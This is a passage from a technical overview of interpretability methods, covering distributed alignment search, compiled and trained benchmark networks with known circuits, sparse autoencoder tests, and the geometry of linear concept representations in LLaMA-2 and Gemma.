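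- **New bracket.** They trained the rotation on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on the one from 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second.
- **Irrelevant context.** They put one of twenty odd sentences in front of the prompt, such as "Badgers brew the finest coffee." IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 without them.
- **New answer words.** They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". IIA was again 0.83, although it fell in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca is presumably already preparing a particular word.

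The new bracket is the most informative of these, because a region that only encoded whether a price was above 5.49 would be wrong for every price between the two lower bounds, about 30% of prices. The result suggests that the region holds the outcome of the comparison, whatever the bound is.

In a control with a random rotation, the score of the left-and-right-boundary algorithm at layer 10, just after the price, fell from 0.83 to 0.53. On an untrained copy of LLaMA, Boundless DAS reached up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. It even found a region that shifted the untrained model's output to the words "dog" and "give", but the score dropped to zero on the new prompts and on a second untrained model. Since a network that can't do the task can reach an IIA of 0.69, there is good reason to ignore the 0.70 and 0.72 in the table above. The drop to zero also shows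 that transfer tests can expose a chance alignment that a single score would not reveal.

### What a middling score can mean

Even at 0.86, some swaps remain unexplained. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied where such failures come from, using a small GPT-2 they fine-tuned to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ from three true-or-false facts. They deliberately used DAS to test a crude hypothesis, that a location holds the final answer. At one location in layer 7, IIA was about 0.78.

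They then grouped inputs by whether swaps between them succeeded, as with the cliques in the BERT experiment. In one group, "o₁ and o₂" was nearly always false, which makes the answer o₃. In the other it was nearly always true, which makes the answer "true". The location seemed to hold only o₃, and a calculation supports this. If each fact is true half the time, swaps at a location that holds only o₃ never fail within a group, fail half the time between groups, and succeed 81% of the time overall.

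Li and colleagues also trained a classifier that successfully predicted the group of a new input. This provides a rule for where the algorithm applies, which the BERT experiment lacked. The rule also indicated the missing variable, "o₁ and o₂", which DAS then found at another location.

### Pronouns and syntax

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to compare three mechanisms in one model. In its texts, a technician goes by "they" and then a customer goes by "she". To refer to the technician again, a model could use the pronoun bound to the technician ("they"), the most recent pronoun ("she"), or the stereotypical one ("he"). Boundless DAS found a region for each mechanism in all six models searched, with best scores from 0.60 to 1.00.

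The regions were less distinct than their names suggest. Trinley and colleagues built three datasets, each meant to isolate one mechanism, and tested every rotation on all three. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the binding rotation scored 0.94 on the stereotype dataset, while the stereotype rotation scored 0.81. On the binding dataset, the binding rotation scored only 0.34, while the recency rotation scored 0.78. Across the models, binding and stereotype largely behaved as one region, and recency was separate.

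Trinley and colleagues also swapped whole activation vectors, without these rotations, and fitted a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms to the resulting pronoun probabilities. They report that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of behaviour. These percentages measure how similar the fitted probabilities are to the recorded ones. Removing binding from the mixture made no difference for OLMo-2-7B, although binding had scored 0.94 in that model under DAS. A region can thus pass the DAS swap test for a mechanism that adds little to a fuller account of the model's answers.

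Grammar allows a sharper test of transfer because a researcher can change all the words and keep the structure. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" makes it ungrammatical to add an object such as "her". They trained a single direction with DAS, but its effect didn't carry over to new vocabulary in a new sentence template. Swapping complete activations, which involves no training, gave consistent results on old and new sentences, so the network's mechanism evidently did generalise.

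Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) got a better result with the same kind of direction in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained directions in one language, for example to switch between "is" and "are", and applied them in another, using fifteen languages in all. The directions transferred, more strongly between languages with similar grammar. The directions had much less effect when the researchers applied them to a different construction or paired the sentences with arbitrary output words.

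Following Kumon and Yanaka, they also tried new grammatical output words, and the directions still mostly outperformed the controls. This check was milder because it kept the rest of the sentence the same. It wasn't possible for pronoun gender. Both studies measured shifts in the odds of a word instead of IIA, so a direction could score well without changing the model's most likely answer.

### A region that fills half the stream

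Multi-digit addition is a natural place to look for an intermediate variable because each column passes a carry of 0 or 1 to the next. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further training that ended in reinforcement learning. Probes applied at the end of the prompt identified the incoming carry 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

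Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of problems with opposite carries, chosen so that the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. The learned regions covered 52.2% and 51.3% of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the second. Swapping the complete activations of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced it. This test is much harder than one with a yes/no answer, because every digit must be right and chance accuracy is close to zero.

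Even if the swap had worked, it would have shown little more than that the carry is somewhere at this layer and token, because the region was so large. A random region with half of the coordinates contains, on average, half of the squared difference between any two activations, so swapping it replaces much of what swapping the whole state would replace. A carry is a single yes/no value, which could in principle fit in one coordinate.

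In the equality network, one coordinate per variable gave an IIA of 0.88, and two gave 0.97. A perfect score required eight per variable, which together filled the layer. That result shows how the layer divides between the two comparisons, but it doesn't narrow down where in the layer they are. In Alpaca, the successful regions took up a much smaller share, 5–10% of the stream, though that is still 200 to 400 coordinates for one yes/no variable.

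A region's size also doesn't reliably show whether the search succeeded. When Boundless DAS found no variable in Alpaca, the region usually shrank to nothing, and Wu and colleagues treated this as a sign of a failed search. In Olmo, the region stayed at half the stream, but the swaps still failed. To judge a region, a researcher needs to compare its score on new inputs with the scores of smaller learned regions and of a random region of the same size.

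### What a rotation assumes

Dalton lists several possible reasons for the failure: the search may have used the wrong location or trained poorly, the model may not use carries as the textbook method does, or it may store them non-linearly. The last reason is a limit of DAS itself, because a rotation followed by a swap of coordinates can isolate a variable only if it occupies a linear subspace. DAS therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis for any variable it is used to find.

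Suppose a network uses two neurons to store one variable as the distance from zero and another as the angle. The base is at (2, 0) and the source is at (0, 1). Transferring only the source's distance to the base should give (1, 0), which is one unit from zero at the base's angle. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), replacing the second gives (2, 1), and replacing both gives (0, 1), which also transfers the angle. Rotating the axes first cannot produce (1, 0) either, even though the two neurons store both variables.

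Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The general theory allows reversible non-linear maps, but they expect these to be hard to train and seldom necessary. A low score with a rotation has at least two possible explanations. The network may not use the variable, or it may use the variable in a form that no set of directions can separate.

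## Networks built or trained to contain a known algorithm

A low DAS score is easier to interpret when researchers already know which variables the network uses. They can arrange this by compiling a known algorithm into the weights or by training a network to respond to swaps as the algorithm predicts. They can then check whether a method finds the algorithm.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token separately, as an MLP does. A "select" operation determines which positions each token reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head.

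Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It needs three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr builds a graph of these operations and computes which values each one can take. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head and assigns these components to layers. Finally, it gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices.

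The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, including a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the input "x a c x" they take these values:

| Stage | Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the MLP | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the attention head | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The MLP acts as a lookup table that writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The attention head's query and key weights compare positions, so the fourth token gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four tokens. The head's value and output weights copy `is_x` into `frac_prevs`, so the fourth token's value of `frac_prevs` is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

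Because this network's algorithm is known, we can work out what each swap should do. Suppose the source input begins with "a" instead of "x". Swapping `is_x` at the first token, after the MLP, should change the last output from 1/2 to 1/4. Swapping the dimensions that encode the token at that same point should change nothing, because the MLP has already read them.

But this network is not a real test of DAS, because its variables are easy to find without it. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, RASP's discrete values and all-or-nothing attention require variables to be orthogonal. Tracr also gives each variable its own coordinates, so a researcher could find `is_x` by inspecting single neurons.

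Lindner and colleagues partly address this by compressing the residual stream. A matrix W maps its D dimensions to a smaller number d, and every component writes through W and reads through its transpose. Gradient descent adjusts only W, to preserve both the output and the values computed at each layer. The compressed models dropped features they didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition, where features share dimensions. Compression makes the representation more realistic, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were entirely zero remain zero.

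### Training a network to pass the swaps

Interchange intervention training starts from an ordinary network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, choose an algorithm, match a variable V with a part Π(V) of the network, and minimise

loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss[algorithm(b, with V set to its value on s), network(b, with Π(V) set to its value on s)]

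Training keeps the alignment fixed and changes the network's weights, whereas DAS uses the same comparison to adjust the alignment. Since the swapped-in activation comes from the source run, gradients flow back through both runs. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

A two-neuron network from the same paper shows the procedure at work. Like the one in the previous section, it should give a positive output, meaning "true", only if p and q are both 1:

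H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

H₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1

The network is right for all four inputs. The alignment assigns p to H₁ and q to H₂. Each neuron has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. Six of these give the wrong answer, so the IIA is 81.25%. One failure occurs with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0). Taking p from the source makes both inputs 1 in the algorithm, so the answer should be "true", but the network's output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false".

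One training step on this pair raises the weight from p to H₁ to about 0.50 and the weight from q to H₂ to about 0.55. It also raises the bias to −0.95 and the output weights slightly above 1. The same swap now gives 0.13, and all 32 swaps succeed. This swap creates a pair of activations, 0.45 and 0.50, that no ordinary input produces, so the step trained the network on a state outside its natural distribution.

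The method was originally meant to make networks generalise better. Geiger and colleagues tried it on three tasks, including the MQNLI task from the BERT experiment, and it outperformed both data augmentation and training the network to predict the algorithm's variables as extra outputs. Researchers later used it to build test cases, which revealed a gap in the loss.

### Why the rest of the network matters

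Parts of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm escape this loss. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, of which only one belongs to the intended circuit. Suppose, with invented weights, that nodes A, B and C each copy x, and that

output = 3A + B − C + 2

If the alignment uses only A, every swap succeeds and the loss is zero, because B and C cancel out. But swapping only B, with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, changes the output from 5 to 9. A discovery method that correctly reported B as part of the network's computation would be counted wrong under the key.

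Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss to prevent this:

strictness loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss[correct answer for b, network(b, with U set to its value on s)]

Here U is any part outside the circuit. Training minimises both losses together with the ordinary error on the task.

Without the addition, many parts outside the circuit affected the output in the sixteen networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely. With it, swapping one such part changed the output at most 9% of the time, and in most cases never. In eleven of the sixteen networks, swapping any single part inside the circuit changed the output essentially every time.

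Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, noticed that the strictness loss still had a loophole because it swapped only one unused part at a time. Two unused attention heads could both duplicate the circuit's work, and a later MLP could ignore whichever output differed. Their version gives every unused part a 50% chance of being in each swap, so the network can't rely on a backup. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for 69 later networks, but the sixteen in their main evaluation predate the change.

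### How discovery methods scored

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Strict training made 85 of them implement compiled RASP programs and the last one implement a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Each layer has up to four attention heads, more than the program needs, so an interpretability method has to rule out the extra heads.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit discovery methods on the sixteen main networks. Each method ranks the connections between components by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes connections that make little difference to it, did best overall. The table shows how often ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network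 would beat a rival's, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rival method | How it ranks connections | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates all effects at once from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, by node | Learns which components to keep | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several steps | 0.56 | 0.10 |
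| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Learns which connections to keep | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The known circuits revealed a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing that earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not found. The result for EAP is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. EAP depends on gradients, so it could fail on these networks for that reason and still work on ordinary models.

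A later test supports that suspicion. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another network to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. Three versions of EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and a version with integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81. Random rankings scored 0.44. Surprisingly, measuring each connection's effect exactly, by patching it, scored only 0.28, so true connections tended to rank below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching gave uneven results because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effect of changing one connection alone may not predict the effect of changing many together. They tested only one such network, so the methods could easily rank differently on another circuit.

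Researchers can also use known circuits to test the score that discovery methods try to maximise. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench networks and replaced some connections in each true circuit with the same number from outside it. They then compared the circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the full network's answer on new prompts. Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full network's when other signals are replaced.

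When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the circuit compared with the true one scored higher on faithfulness but did worse on new prompts in 0–9% of comparisons, depending on the network, and the losses were tiny. When the replacements were zeros, the figure reached 77%. In a network that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, it was 72%, and the higher-scoring circuits matched the full network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the true circuit, on average. A better search can't fix this, because the true circuit would still score lower even if the search found it.

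After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test how well language-model agents can do this. In its benchmark, agents receive the correct circuit and must explain its components. The benchmark covers 163 components in 84 circuits.

### Known features for sparse autoencoders

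Gupta and colleagues did not test DAS or sparse autoencoders. Their training matches variables with whole attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't specify which subspace within those components holds a variable. Each network also performs a single task and has too few features for a sparse autoencoder to separate. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks to hold variables in chosen subspaces, so that the subspaces DAS finds could be checked against known ones.

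Researchers have instead tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each activation has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Three designs accounted for 67–73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

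*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) studied nested features, where one occurs only when another does. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that an ideal sparse solution merges such features. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders neither merged the features nor recovered the full dictionary. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with the nearest true one (roughly 45 to 60 degrees apart). The threshold for recovery was 0.95, or about 18 degrees. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so recovery may be possible with other settings.

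Random directions may be harder or easier to recover than real features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add correlations and hierarchies between features in *SynthSAEBench*. They regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. They also found that one design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

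*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to examine the benchmarks. It compares 35 trained autoencoders with damaged copies and with a perfect one made from the true directions. A benchmark that gives the perfect autoencoder and a damaged copy similar scores is not measuring whether the features are right.

These results show that good reconstruction isn't enough to establish that an autoencoder's learned directions are features. They also show that an autoencoder can fail to find a feature when the linear representation hypothesis is true, so that failure isn't evidence against the hypothesis. The results can't show whether a network uses a feature, because no network computes anything from these activations.

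### Whether constructed networks are too unusual

The main objection to constructed networks is that a method can succeed or fail on them for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models. This is plainly a risk with Tracr, since most weights in its networks are zero and every variable has its own dimensions.

Strict training removes some of these peculiarities. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of the Tracr network and the strictly trained network with that of a network trained normally on the same task. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also removed the parts of each network that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies of the strictly trained networks had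 a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks.

Networks with similar weights can still be organised differently. Gupta and colleagues also examined the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. With one early MLP excluded, swapping a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. The corresponding figures in InterpBench are often near 100% and zero. Ordinary networks seem to spread a computation across more components, or to contain more backups, which makes the boundary of a circuit much harder to locate.

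The tasks are also simple. Many apply a function such as squaring to each number separately, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso judged some of the early ones to be pure memorisation. They trained several circuits through the same MLP, hoping to get neurons with more than one role, but had no time to check whether they had. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) is more realistic because it trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled algorithm's internal states, while Liu and Chen plant only extra pathways.

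In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers normally on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. They rewrote each transformer as a RASP program and used interventions to find a small part of the program that was sufficient. When the transformer could handle inputs longer than those in training, this part was often simple and readable. This is a good reply to the objection that no trained network would implement such a program, but it doesn't extend to large language models, which perform thousands of tasks with the same weights.

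Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find a circuit in these small networks won't find one in a large model. This argument works only if the small network is easier in every respect that matters to the method. But the tiny gradients make the network harder for EAP in a way that may have nothing to do with its size.

### In what sense the algorithm is known

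A researcher can read a Tracr network's algorithm from its weights, but for a network trained to pass swaps, the evidence that it contains the algorithm is that it passes them. If a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the expected features in such a trained network, either the autoencoder is at fault or the training never put those features there. Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

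The circularity doesn't undermine the claim that the network satisfies causal abstraction. Causal abstraction is defined by interventions, so a network that passes every swap satisfies it, regardless of how it was trained. Passing the swaps doesn't show that the rest of the network contributes nothing. Testing that requires interventions that were not part of training, and Gupta and colleagues ran two kinds.

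Replacing one outside part with its average activation almost never changed the output. But in a network that tracks the balance of open and closed brackets, for half of the outside parts, replacing the part with zeros changed the output at least 75% of the time. The strictness loss allows this because it only discourages an outside part from varying in ways that affect the answer. The part can still supply a constant that the network needs, and setting the part to zero removes that constant.

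Replacing all the outside parts with their averages at once was also damaging. Accuracy on the classification tasks fell to between 63% and 100%. On the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, accuracy fell to zero when any error of 0.05 or more counted as wrong. It was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a wide tolerance for an answer between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many replacements at once may push the activations outside their natural range. Backups may also be the cause, since these networks were trained before the training method was changed to discourage them.

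The answer key therefore favours methods that use the same kind of intervention as the training did. A method that replaces activations with zeros could correctly report that the network needs a part outside the known circuit, yet be scored as wrong. This may explain some of the misranking that Geng and colleagues found with zeros, but not all of it, because zeros also caused misranking in 56% of comparisons for a published year-comparison circuit in an ordinary language model.

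Running a method on both the compiled and the trained version of a program helps separate these explanations. If the method misses a variable in the compiled network, the method is at fault. If it misses the variable only in the trained network, the answer key needs checking with an intervention that training did not use. For almost every program, ACDC identified components at least as well in the Tracr version as in the trained one, which suggests that the trained networks are harder to analyze.

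## Concept directions in LLaMA-2

DAS and sparse autoencoders both assume that networks represent concepts linearly, but researchers have meant several different things by this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives the idea precise definitions, proves how they are related, and tests them on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

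### Three meanings of "linear"

Gender illustrates each meaning. The subspace claim is that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man". The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read from an activation how likely the next word is to be female. The intervention claim is that adding a steering vector makes female words more likely without changing anything else, such as the language.

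None of these claims obviously implies the others. Park and colleagues connect them through a language model's last step, which turns the final activation into probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token):

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the embedding of the context x, which is the last layer's activation at the last token. The unembedding vector γ(y) is a list of weights for the word y and is the same in every context. The sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary.

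### Concepts as pairs of words

In this framework, a concept is a feature of the next word that can change while everything else stays the same. Each concept has two values in a fixed order, as in male⇒female. The two words in a counterfactual pair, such as (man, woman) or (king, queen), differ only in that concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't become both French and Russian.

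The unembedding representation of male⇒female is a direction γ_W that all its counterfactual pairs share:

γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W

The positive number α can differ from pair to pair. The embedding representation λ_W is the corresponding direction between contexts, such as from "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must give different probabilities to a female word but the same probability to each value of any separable concept.

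### From word pairs to a probe

The measurement theorem takes only a few lines. Both words' probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)]
= λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king)
= λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]
= α λ(x)·γ_W

γ_W therefore works as the weights of a linear probe for gender. The first two steps hold for any two words, so the log-odds of "toaster" against "penguin" are also linear in the activation. Only the last step uses the concept. To use one direction for every pair, it assumes that the pairs' difference vectors are parallel, which only an experiment can check.

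A trained probe may find a different direction from the one given by word pairs. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. The direction from word pairs avoids this because "king" and "queen" are both English.

### Steering one concept at a time

Suppose an experimenter adds c times λ_W to the context's embedding. The intervention theorem states that the odds of "queen" against "king" rise as c increases, while the odds of "roi" against "king" stay constant. In terms of directions, this means

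λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

Without the second condition, half of all directions would count as gender vectors, because half have a positive product with γ_W and so make "queen" more likely relative to "king". A random vector from that half would also shift the language, the tense and much else, so nobody could attribute the result to gender. If the model has enough separable concepts, the second condition leaves only one possible direction for λ_W.

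### Same predictions, different angles

Training determines the products λ·γ but not the angles between concepts. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and multiplying every λ by the inverse of A's transpose leaves every product unchanged, so every prediction stays the same.

For a two-dimensional example, let A map (a, b) to (a + b, b). Its inverse transpose maps (a, b) to (a, b − a), so a context at (1, 2) moves to (1, 1).

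| Word | γ before | γ after | Score λ·γ, before and after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 9% |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 24% |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 64% |

Before the change, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (0, 1), so they are at right angles. Afterwards, the gender direction is still (1, 0), but the French direction is (1, 1), so they are 45° apart.

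The change also means that probing and steering require different vectors. In the old coordinates, adding (1, 0) to the context affects only gender. In the new coordinates, it raises the score of "roi" as much as that of "queen", so it also makes French more likely. The vector that changes only gender is now (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with "queen", 0 with "roi" and 1 with "reine".

### The causal inner product

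An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual one is u·v, but u·Mv is also an inner product if M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

Such an inner product turns probe directions into steering vectors. The vector Mγ_W has a positive product with γ_W and a zero product with γ_Z for every concept Z separable from W. Those are the two conditions on λ_W, so Mγ_W equals λ_W up to scale. This is useful because pairs of words that differ in a single concept are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that do.

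Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Instead, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals almost nothing about a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, shouldn't indicate whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then use the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors:

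M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

For the four words in the new coordinates, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by this inverse gives (4, −4), which is the correct steering direction. Its dot product with the French direction (1, 1) is zero.

Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal doesn't fully determine M, because it fixes the angles between independent concept directions but not their lengths. In LLaMA-2-7B, this leaves 4,096 arbitrary numbers. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing them and picked the inverse covariance for M because it gives a simple formula.

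### The experiments on LLaMA-2

The experiments covered 27 concepts, mostly from BATS, a published set of word analogies. Many are grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense. Others include country⇒capital, four pairs of languages, and frequent⇒infrequent, as in (bad, terrible). Each concept had between 4 word pairs (pronoun⇒possessive) and 63 (noun⇒plural). Every word had to be a single token, which excluded "princess".

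Park and colleagues calculated a direction for each concept by averaging the differences between its paired words. To test a pair, they left it out of the average and measured how far its own difference extended along the resulting direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in (bus, seats).

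This is good evidence for shared directions, but completing an analogy is a stronger test because the arithmetic must produce the right word. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on BATS.

Under the estimated causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Most of the exceptions made sense, such as the overlaps among verb forms and among language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

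The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, although it made the frequent⇒infrequent concept overlap with many separable concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B, it failed to capture the concepts' meaning, while the causal inner product still worked.

Used as a probe, the French⇒Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages even though it was computed only from word pairs, while the male⇒female direction did not distinguish them. This result goes beyond the measurement theorem, which covers only the odds of the next word.

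**Steering.** Park and colleagues used fifteen prompts for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king". The capitalisation vector raised the odds of "King" but hardly changed those of "queen", and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either.

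When the intervention was strong enough, "queen" became the most likely continuation of "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely continuation became "woman", followed by "queen".

### What a last-layer test covers

These results support linear representations of next-word concepts at the final layer. They don't test whether the network uses a feature in an earlier layer. After λ(x), only the product with each unembedding vector remains, so adding a vector v changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

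v·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

The formula doesn't include the context, so the change is the same for all fifteen openings, whatever computation in LLaMA-2 produced "king". The steering experiment checks a fact about the unembedding weights, namely that the gender vector has a large product with one word difference and a small product with the other. An interchange intervention in the middle of the network differs because the remaining layers must process the altered activation.

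Lee and colleagues therefore warn against using these theorems to justify claims about earlier layers. Probing and steering for sentiment, for example, work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final layers, so a result at one layer may not hold at another.

The definition of a concept is also narrow. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, point out that no pair of single words differs only in truthfulness or sycophancy. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, because they are also different playing cards.

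### From pairs to categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not referring to an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to such concepts by adding the condition that a vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without favouring some animals over others.

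Every animal word must therefore have the same product with the vector. If the product were larger for "dog" than for "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The shared value gives the vector a natural length, so vectors for different categories can be added and subtracted. Categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile then form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one category at each corner.

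The condition also implies right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Since the animal vector mustn't favour birds over mammals, it must be orthogonal to the difference between their vectors. Similarly, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus an orthogonal part:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. The predicted score was 1 for members of the category and 0 for non-members. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, held-out words also scored close to 0.

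They then added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories and measured the change in log-odds for that contrast and for a narrower contrast within it. The ± values are standard deviations over word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
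| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly changed on average, but individual word pairs changed more. A 1.22 change in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. So the vectors are selective between categories but not between particular words.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and maps a concept at an earlier layer to its parent category at a later one. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a category by its attributes, such as having feathers, rather than by listing its members.

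### Whether the geometry appears everywhere

Golechha and colleagues object that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Using the original code, they found similar right angles between joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions. They also found right angles for nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". Even a random, untrained unembedding matrix produced the same geometry.

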